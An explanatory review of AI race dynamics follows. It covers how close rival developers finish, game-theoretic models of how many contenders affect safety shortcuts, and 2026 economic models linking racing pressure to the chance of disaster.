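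Using the effective number of contenders roughly adjusts for their unequal sizes. Measured by computing power, the five American developers have an effective number of 4.5. Using that for n reduces the chance of a near-tie from 28 per cent to 25 per cent. If OpenAI and Anthropic outgrew the other three until the effective number fell to 2.9, the chance would be about 15 per cent. The formula assumes a whole number of contenders, so these figures show only the direction and approximate size of the change.

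### What pulls contenders together

The calculations also assume that contenders' arrival times are independent, which is clearly false for AI companies. Several of them wait for the same generation of chips, so a delay in producing it would hold them all up, and a published method can help them all. Such shared influences shift every arrival date by a similar amount, so they cancel out when one date is subtracted from another. If they account for half of the variance in the bell-curve example, the mean gap between the first two of five contenders falls from 8.0 months to 5.7, and the mean gap between two contenders falls from 13.5 months to 9.6.

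Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them and sometimes found new contenders. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an analysis of companies' research, describes how rapidly OpenAI caught up with Google's laboratories and notes that Anthropic, which emerged in 2021, started with many former OpenAI employees. A company founded this way begins close to an existing leader, so it raises the odds of a near-tie more than an entrant that starts without that knowledge.

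Falling costs help followers too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads in AI erode quickly, and cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running models between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This is evidence that followers can soon afford what the leaders had a year or two ago. It is weaker evidence that they can match the newest models, because developing a better model has its own costs.

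The economist Li Gan models imitation more exactly in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). A follower advances partly through its own research, at speed a, and partly through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap every month. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, which is a lag of (1 − a/v)/δ months. In one of Gan's examples, a follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. These figures imply that the follower's own research moves at about a fifth of the leader's speed and that diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month.

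Diffusion weakens as the gap narrows, so in this example the follower stays six months behind indefinitely. If the leader halved diffusion, for instance through better security, its lead would settle at 12 months. If diffusion doubled, the lead would shrink to three months. Imitation can explain why a follower stays at a steady distance, but a follower needs faster research of its own to draw level. The example's lag and catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the strength of diffusion inferred from them is also an estimate.

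In the extreme case, described in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), all companies publish their capability findings immediately, and none can get ahead. Publishing only the weights of a finished model has much less effect.

When the first contender succeeds, its rivals learn that the goal is possible, even if the contenders share nothing. They may then receive more money or drop research that now looks like a dead end. If this doubled the remaining contenders' monthly chances of success, the odds of a near-tie among five contenders in the constant-rate model would rise from 28 to 49 per cent.

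### What lets a leader pull away

Success can also attract the resources for more success. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) argues that the best researchers prefer to work together at the laboratories making the most exciting advances, and that start-ups probably can't keep competing for chips without a larger partner. The second claim has held up fairly well, since Anthropic and OpenAI still rent most of their computing power from much larger companies. But the paper also points out that the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic had already weakened the idea that one company would take everything.

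The leader might gain most from AI that speeds up AI research, but a lead can grow in capability without growing in time. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares two rivals to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Likewise, suppose AI makes research ten times faster for every company that reaches a given threshold. A company with a three-month lead makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed before its rival reaches the threshold, so its lead in capability grows tenfold while its lead in time stays at three months.

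The author had earlier overlooked what happens when most new ideas are public. In his revised analogy, 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. As shared progress speeds up, the leader's private ideas keep it ahead for less time. If it has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and a company can find ten a month, it is ten months ahead. If shared progress lets everyone find 100 a month, the same 100 ideas put it only one month ahead. He therefore came to think that a company would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead through a period of rapid progress if it produced only a small fraction of that progress. He thought a company that did 30 per cent of the important research itself might still manage it.

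A lead in time can grow if the leader has more chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles research speed. Ignoring diffusion, a follower with a quarter of the leader's research computing power would then need 12 months for a stage that takes the leader six. If it began the stage three months late, it would finish nine months late. Chinese developers could face this problem if computing power becomes the main limit on progress.

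How quickly any of this could happen is uncertain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop from better AI to faster research. In the model, the loop is weaker when developers take longer to train, test and deploy each new system, and it weakens as capability rises because further improvements become harder to find. If an improvement takes six months to speed up research and the lead is three months, the follower reaches the threshold before the leader has gained anything from crossing it. A small lead is most likely to grow when this delay is short and the leader can keep its new methods secret.

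### What the measured leads show

Judging by released models, AI developers seem to finish closer together than five independent contenders would. The Decoder reports that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index for about seven weeks, whereas in the constant-rate model a second contender arrives within three months of the first only 28 per cent of the time. Shared chips, staff moves and imitation could explain much of the difference.

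However, some of the lead changes happened within one company, as when OpenAI's o3-pro overtook its own o3. Others are too small to be certain. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90 per cent range of 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the lead from it in March 2025, scores 144.6, with a range of 142.6 to 147.3. The ranges overlap, so Google may not have been ahead. This uncertainty matters less for identifying near-ties than for ranking models, because models that can't be reliably ranked are usually close anyway.

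The gap between countries is wider and steadier. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The two countries would have been in a near-tie at times under a six-month cutoff, but never under a three-month one. A steady lag is roughly what Gan's model of a follower that depends on diffusion would predict, though it could have other causes.

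Converting these gaps into months is inexact. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones, with an average gap of 8 index points. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Both figures may be right, since the best score rises in jumps and may have risen faster than usual in early 2026. But the method of measurement can evidently change the estimated lead by several months.

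The threshold may also differ from an ordinary score on the index, because automating research requires enough chips to run many copies of the model and the experiments they propose. A leader could also keep its best research model for its own use, so rivals would have no outputs to train on. In that case, lags measured while companies were selling their best models would understate the gap. If the leading companies reach the threshold much as they have reached each new level of the index, two American companies would probably arrive within three months of each other and a Chinese company probably would not, but it is much less clear that they will reach it that way.

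### Why the same gap means more when progress is faster

How much a leader can do with a lead of a few months depends on how much progress happens in that time. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of a little under 5 points at the earlier pace and almost 9 at the later one. A follower could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew.

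After the threshold, the difference could be much larger. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and capability rises from 0 to 1 on an invented scale. Progress accelerates because better models help with research and because computing power keeps growing. By Gan's equations, the leader covers about 4 per cent of the scale in the first three months and about half of it in the last three. A rival on the same path but three months behind would be close to the leader at the start of the period, but only about halfway up the scale when the leader finished.

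The same reasoning suggests that a shorter lead could be enough for one side to dominate the other. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* starts from the claim that a 30-year technological lead was enough during and after the industrial revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. The author calls this a plausible conjecture, and it relies on a loose comparison with the past. It also assumes that all technologies would speed up together. Factories, power plants and armies might take years to make use of AI's discoveries, which would give a rival time to catch up.

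A three-month cutoff can therefore cover very different situations. Near the threshold, a runner-up three months behind might still win by cutting some of its safety work. A year or so later, with the leader advancing several times as fast, taking risks might not be enough to close the same three-month gap.

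## How extra contenders affect safety shortcuts: the 2013 race model

A contender that is slightly behind can sometimes win by skipping safety work, and a leader that expects this may skip some of its own. Extra contenders should therefore make a race more dangerous if the gaps between contenders are smaller in larger fields. Armstrong and colleagues built their 2013 model to study this problem, and several later models extend it.

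### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with the same even spread as in the gap calculations. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions have no effect. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards that rival. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

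The capability range μ determines how much a team can gain by taking risks, relative to differences in capability. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so dropping all precautions brings a gain equal to half the capability range if μ is 2, but only a tenth if μ is 10. Each team maximises its expected payoff, and the resulting Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

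### The probability of disaster in three cases

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Whatever the capability of its best rival, the chance that its own lies within ε below that is ε/μ, so its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

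s = μ/(en),

and the probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, all teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

In the formula, a team's safety shortcuts harm it only if it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field. An extra team therefore reduces the harm each team can expect from its own shortcuts, while the gain from a shortcut stays the same.

In the second case, each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. The same comparison of gain and cost gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the extra safety that a team chooses for each extra point of capability. The solution is

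s = x/(en − e + 1),

with a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The strongest team always wins, and the mean of the highest of n capabilities is nμ/(n + 1). If μ is less than en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is therefore 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). If μ is larger, strong teams choose complete safety, and the probability is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

In the third case, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader chooses safety level S, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below S − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most S − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)S. The runner-up has no reason to try to overtake if S is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses S = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety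 level of 0.4 and causes a disaster 60 per cent of the time.

Since the mean gap is μ/(n + 1), the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is less than e. When μ is larger, the gap can be wider than the leader needs for complete safety, which adds (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) to the probability.

### Two teams against five

The table gives the probability of disaster from these formulas at an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2.

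| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 82% |

For two teams that know everything, the formula gives 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 41.7 per cent. For five such teams it gives 1 − 2/6 + 1/192, or 67.2 per cent. The rows are nearly the same with five or more teams, so at this level of enmity what the teams know matters mostly when there are few of them.

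Two uninformed teams choose complete safety only if μ is at least 2, so the zero in the first row would become a positive risk at any smaller value. Adding a third team at μ = 2 raises the risk to 33 per cent. The percentages are also based on an extreme enmity of 1, at which a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the risk with five fully informed teams falls from 67 to 45 per cent. Keeping enmity at 1 but reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk to 42 per cent, so in this example halving enmity helps almost as much as removing three teams.

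These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI and it isn't clear how anyone would. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise the risk and which matter most.

### When more teams make the race safer

Extra teams can lower the risk in the second case, where each team knows only its own capability, but never in the first or third. At an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 4, the risk in the second case is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and that a weak team is less likely to win a larger race.

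Adding teams also has an opposing effect, because the winner cuts safety by less on average. With two teams, a team cuts its safety only if its capability is below 1.5, while with five it does so below 3. The winner takes a risk only if every team's capability is below that level, which has a 14 per cent chance with two teams and a 24 per cent chance with five. When that happens, the best of five teams is usually only a little below the level, so it cuts less. The average risk when the winner cuts safety is 33 per cent with two teams and 17 per cent with five. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall risk of 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

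The exception is narrow, because extra teams help mainly when the race is already fairly safe. At the same settings, the risk is lowest with three or four teams, at about 3 per cent, and rises to 6 per cent with six teams and 34 per cent with ten. Five teams are safer than two only if the capability range exceeds about 3.8 at an enmity of 0.5, or 7.3 at an enmity of 1. At those thresholds, the risk with two teams is only about 5 and 2.5 per cent respectively. If the teams in the example knew everyone's capability, going from two to five would raise the risk from 12 to 27 per cent.

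### Why more information raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Learning that it is strong does not make a team more careful, even though its advantage would let it be. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of μ, chooses a safety level of μ/(en − e + 1), which is never higher than the μ/(en) it would have chosen without knowing its capability. Every weaker team chooses less. Stronger teams use part of their advantage for safety, so scores differ by less than capabilities do, and a team can overtake more rivals with a small shortcut.

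Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities depends on the range of capability, μ, and the enmity between them. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is risky only when every team is weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as the range grows. If teams know everything, the runner-up only has to be close to the leader, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ. Secrecy between teams is therefore safer when capability matters a lot. With low enmity and a small range, openness can be safer. For two teams at an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 1, the risk is 56 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both know everything.

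AI companies in 2026 are between these cases, since they can test each other's released models but not their unreleased ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might do better to keep what they know private when capability or enmity is high, but add that this secrecy can damage the trust an agreement would need.

### Sharing the prize

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner donates a share τ, losing is less bad for the other firms because part of the prize goes to something they value. The effect on safety is the same as multiplying enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d is how bad firms consider the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

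For example, if firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls by 44 per cent. Five firms with full information, a starting enmity of 1 and a range of 2 would see their risk of disaster fall from 67 to 49 per cent.

The pledge is more attractive to each firm when more firms are competing. At an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 2, two firms both gain from pledging the whole prize if d is at most about 0.42. With five firms the limit is about 0.67, so they would accept donations to causes they like less than a rival's victory. Each of the five is less likely to win the money it pledges, and each avoids a more dangerous race.

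This result depends on the pledge taking effect only if every firm signs, so that no firm can benefit from the safer race while keeping its own profits. It also depends on the winner keeping its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner's profits might make it powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, but they argue that firms would have strong reasons to find credible ways to commit.

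### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A parameter m, called *decisiveness*, measures how reliably the higher score wins. A state half a point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time when m is 2 and 99 per cent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

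Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small shortcut greatly increases the chance of winning. The effect of information also depends on m. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a range of 1.44, giving both states full information makes the race riskier only if m is above about 6. Below that, a state that can see it is far behind does better to give up than to gamble, and two states that are close together have less to gain from taking shortcuts.

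Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers argue that Soviet leaders might have avoided this buildup by revealing how few missiles they had. The example fits the model only loosely, since it shows a state building more weapons out of fear of being behind, not accepting a greater risk of accidents.

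Their model has only two states, but its rule for who wins extends easily to more. If n states have equal capability, the equilibrium safety level is n/((n − 1)em), capped at 1. With an enmity of 1 and m = 4, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two states, 63 per cent with three, 69 per cent with five and 72 per cent with ten, and it never passes 75 per cent. In a large field where luck matters a lot, each state has a small chance of winning and a shortcut adds only a little to it, so the benefit of shortcuts shrinks along with their downside. Extra contenders still make the race more dangerous, but most of the increase comes from the first one or two.

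### Developers who copy each other

Other models replace teams that calculate their best strategy with a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers race in pairs for a large prize. Unsafe developers work faster but risk losing everything in a setback.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, the outcome depends on the probability of a setback. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development is better for the population as a whole, because everyone gets the benefits sooner. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety on their own. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues report that these results also hold for races with more than two teams, except that the upper threshold moves.

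Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, then varied who races against whom. When each developer competed with its four neighbours on a grid, the results hardly changed. When a few developers had many competitors and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much less common. A likely reason is that well-connected developers enter more races and earn more, so others copy them. Those that are unsafe earn less once their competitors copy them, while those that are safe keep doing well because their competitors become safe too.

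This may not apply well to the most advanced AI companies. The simulations used populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers, while the leading American and Chinese developers number about a dozen and mostly compete directly with each other. Cimpeanu and colleagues also varied only who competed with whom, and every race still had two sides.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

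Each participant played a company competing with one other. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

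Participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time with the 10 per cent maximum, 55.8 per cent with the 60 per cent maximum and 56.4 per cent with the 90 per cent maximum. The last two figures are high given how much less two players earn when both choose Unsafe. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 27 units each with the 60 per cent maximum and 7 with the 90 per cent maximum. But a player who stayed safe against an unsafe rival would lose the race and earn only about 5.

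Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting data, that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Their main findings come from later, exploratory analysis. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. An unsafe move by the rival roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe next.

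The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. But this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that such associations do not show that one round's move caused the next.

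Every race had two players, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of the number of players. Running the same game with groups of two, three and five would test it. A reckless player also endangered only their own earnings, while in the 2013 model a disaster ruins everyone. The participants were ordinary internet users playing for a few pounds, and executives or officials might behave differently.

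### What the model leaves out

The 2013 model gives every team the same chances at the start, although real contenders have very unequal computing power. When everyone's capability is known, a team certain to finish well behind has no effect, because the leader responds only to the runner-up. In the no-information formula, such a team would count as much as any other. Simply counting contenders when using the model therefore exaggerates the danger from weak ones.

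The teams in the 2013 model all respond to being behind in the same way. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a leader and a laggard, and find that a laggard will not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by the same group found that a larger gap makes the race riskier when enmity is high. In the 2013 model, a larger gap between known capabilities never makes the race riskier.

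The results also depend on the assumption that capabilities are spread evenly. At an enmity of 1 and a range of 2, when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, an even spread gives a risk of 42 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. A bell curve with the same standard deviation gives about 44, 63 and 70 per cent. Extra teams still raise the risk on a bell curve, but by less once there are several.

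The prize is also all-or-nothing, so one team wins and the others all get the same amount however close they were. AI companies do not seem to compete this way at present, since several sell similar models and earn large revenues at the same time. A low enmity may therefore be more realistic for a race between companies than the value of 1 in the table. Governments that fear domination by the winner could have much more to lose. The two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) therefore counts the loss from being subordinated to the winner separately from the loss in a disaster, so a country can fear disaster more than defeat.

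Perhaps the most serious simplification is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond when a rival cuts corners, or slow down on condition that others do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that a static race leaves out what rivals can observe and how they coordinate over time. Yet participants in the experiment reacted most strongly to what their rival had just done. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed over time and found that the same firms could end up either racing or holding back, depending on what each expected of the other.

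## How extra contenders affect speed: economic models from 2026

The 2013 race model treats speed only as what a team gains by taking safety shortcuts. In 2026, several economists published models of how fast developers go when speed itself adds to the danger. In two of these models, more developers make the race faster and riskier. This result depends on how the dangers from separate developers combine, and a closely related model from 2025 gives the opposite result.

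### Two reasons to hurry

A disaster would destroy every firm's business, but a firm deciding how fast to go counts only its own loss. If one of five equal firms in an industry speeds up, it bears a fifth of the expected harm and the other four bear the rest. Economists call a cost that falls on others an *externality*.

The other reason is the *contest*. A firm that arrives earlier has a better chance of dominating the market, but its rivals' chances fall. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, because one of the firms would win anyway. A single firm would face neither pressure, since it would bear all the harm its speed caused to the industry and have no rivals to beat.

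### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and a catastrophe is more likely if AGI arrives.

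A much simpler example than theirs shows why this happens. Suppose *n* firms split a fixed pool of money equally, and each spends a share *v* of its money on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed. If it wins, it causes a disaster with probability *v*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster is worth −1 to every firm.

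When firms start from equal shares, spending a little more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning at a rate of (n − 1)/(n²v). A win is safe with probability 1 − v, so this raises the firm's expected payoff at a rate of (n − 1)(1 − v)/(n²v). The extra spending also makes the firm's own victory more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff at a rate of 2/n, because the firm wins 1/n of the time and a disaster then replaces a gain of 1 with a loss of 1. The two effects balance when v = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

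| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With four or more firms, each expects to be worse off than if nobody built the technology, but none gains by leaving. If one of four firms left, the other three would still cause a disaster 25 per cent of the time, so the firm that left would expect a payoff of −0.25 instead of −0.09.

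Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size in their model. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

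In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can put more into both safety and speed. Once firms expect to lose from success, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with different mathematics. It treats building AGI as an option that a firm can exercise at any time, and identifies a "suicide region", conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper contrasts this region with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that the threat of a terrible enough shared disaster makes both sides hold back. In the suicide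 region, a firm gains little by holding back because its rival may cause the disaster anyway.

### The price of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much safety a lab must gain before it will accept a month's delay. The model covers the period of accelerating AI progress, 18 months at full speed, in the scenario described earlier. Each lab has the same computing power and chooses what share to use for making its models more capable. It uses a fixed 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

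Danger in the economic model depends on the *hazard*, the monthly rate at which disaster occurs if it hasn't already. The *cumulative hazard* is the running total. At 1 per cent a month, it reaches 0.12 after a year, which gives an 11 per cent chance of disaster. Danger rises with the capability of AI models and with rapid progress to models whose properties nobody knows. Safety research accumulates and reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds.

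Delay therefore gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means labs spend longer at each level. The net benefit is the *value of a month*, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. In the main scenario, it is about 0.08 when labs use half their computing power for capability research. If every lab then took a month longer, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent.

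Suppose one of three labs arrives a month earlier than planned. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, so receiving money a month sooner makes it worth 0.25 per cent more. The lab's chance of winning the market also rises from 33.3 to about 35 per cent. The prize is worth three times what each lab's business would be worth without it, so this raises the lab's expected total by 2.5 per cent. The gains total 2.75 per cent. Arriving early also adds hazard, but the lab's own systems produce only a third of the industry's hazard, so the lab loses a third of the value of a month. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the value of that month is at least three times 2.75 per cent, or 8.25 per cent.

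For N labs, the value of a month must be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to win. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start helps. At the value Gan uses, 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan calls the whole expression the racing *hurdle*. Adding a lab raises the first term because each lab then counts a smaller part of the industry's harm, and it raises the second because there is one more rival to take the prize from.

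A rule setting the same research share for every lab would lower the hurdle to r, or 0.25 per cent. If all the labs arrive a month later, none loses ground, and the only cost is getting the money a month later. Three racing labs therefore require 33 times as much safety to accept a month's delay as they would if they chose their speed together.

### Two, three and four labs

The table shows the hurdle and what follows from it in Gan's main scenario. The hurdle for five labs is calculated from the formula.

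| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a third lab causes most of the increase in risk. The hurdle rises steadily, but the value of a month rises slowly once labs spend more than a few per cent on research, so a modest increase in the hurdle leads them to spend a much larger share. With four labs, research spending reaches 95 per cent, the most that the fixed safety share allows, so a fifth lab can't raise it.

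These figures describe an assumed scenario and are not estimates. The 75 per cent chance of disaster, the 18-month period and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the model's contest sensitivity to produce that share. The three-lab row is therefore an input, while the rows for two, four and five labs are results that depend on the same assumptions.

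The contest's sensitivity to a head start matters about as much as the number of labs. If the contest is half as sensitive, three labs spend 8 per cent on research and the chance of disaster is 49 per cent, lower than with two labs in the main scenario. If it is twice as sensitive, three labs reach the 95 per cent limit. Having customers who can easily switch to a later, better model might therefore slow the race more than losing one competitor.

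The common-rule row describes an almost complete halt in capability research, but the labs still finish. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months a lab has nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, and 0.06 per cent of that is more than its entire original stock. Any rule seems unlikely to hold for almost six years while that much hardware piled up. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the labs' best choice would be to spend 7.7 per cent on research, and the chance of disaster would be 47 per cent.

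Gan also examines a milder scenario in which racing carries a 25 per cent chance of disaster, which a common rule reduces to 3.8 per cent. The calibration fails when the chance is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the externality are then enough to push labs past the assumed 50 per cent share even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although these are not estimates for a race at full speed.

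### Which pressure matters more

Gan removes the two pressures from the three-lab race one at a time. If the prize goes to a lab at random instead of by contest, the labs spend 0.33 per cent on research and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 12 per cent. If the contest remains but each lab counts all the harm from its own speed, they spend 3.1 per cent and the chance falls to 33 per cent.

Removing either pressure has a large effect because the two multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm behaves as though every benefit of speed were three times as large, including the better odds of winning. The contest therefore explains 91 per cent of the difference between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it before the other pressure, and 39 per cent if he removes it after. In the milder scenario, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent.

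Safety research alone helps less than it seems to, because labs speed up when the race becomes safer. If safety research became a quarter more productive and labs kept to their old speed, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent.

### Do the dangers add up?

In Gan's main scenario, the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs, so a fourth lab raises the risk only by changing how the others behave. This assumption isolates the effect of competition, but it is unrealistic if each lab's systems are a separate source of danger.

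Gan therefore also considers a fixed hazard for each lab. The risk each lab bears from its own speed then stays the same as the field grows, instead of shrinking. By Gan's formula, the hurdle is 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 per cent with three, 8.0 per cent with four and 7.5 per cent with five. It falls after the third lab because each lab's chance of the prize gets smaller, and a head start adds less to it. Individual labs may therefore slow down a little as the field grows. The total risk still rises with each added lab, at least up to five, because more labs could cause a disaster.

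In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), extra competitors make the race safer. Polborn, who later co-wrote the paper on the fixed pool, assumes that each developer chooses how much to restrict its technology, and that a disaster hits everyone if any system's freedom reaches some unknown level. The risk of disaster therefore depends only on the least restricted system. If there is no disaster, developers with fewer restrictions have stronger products and a better chance of winning.

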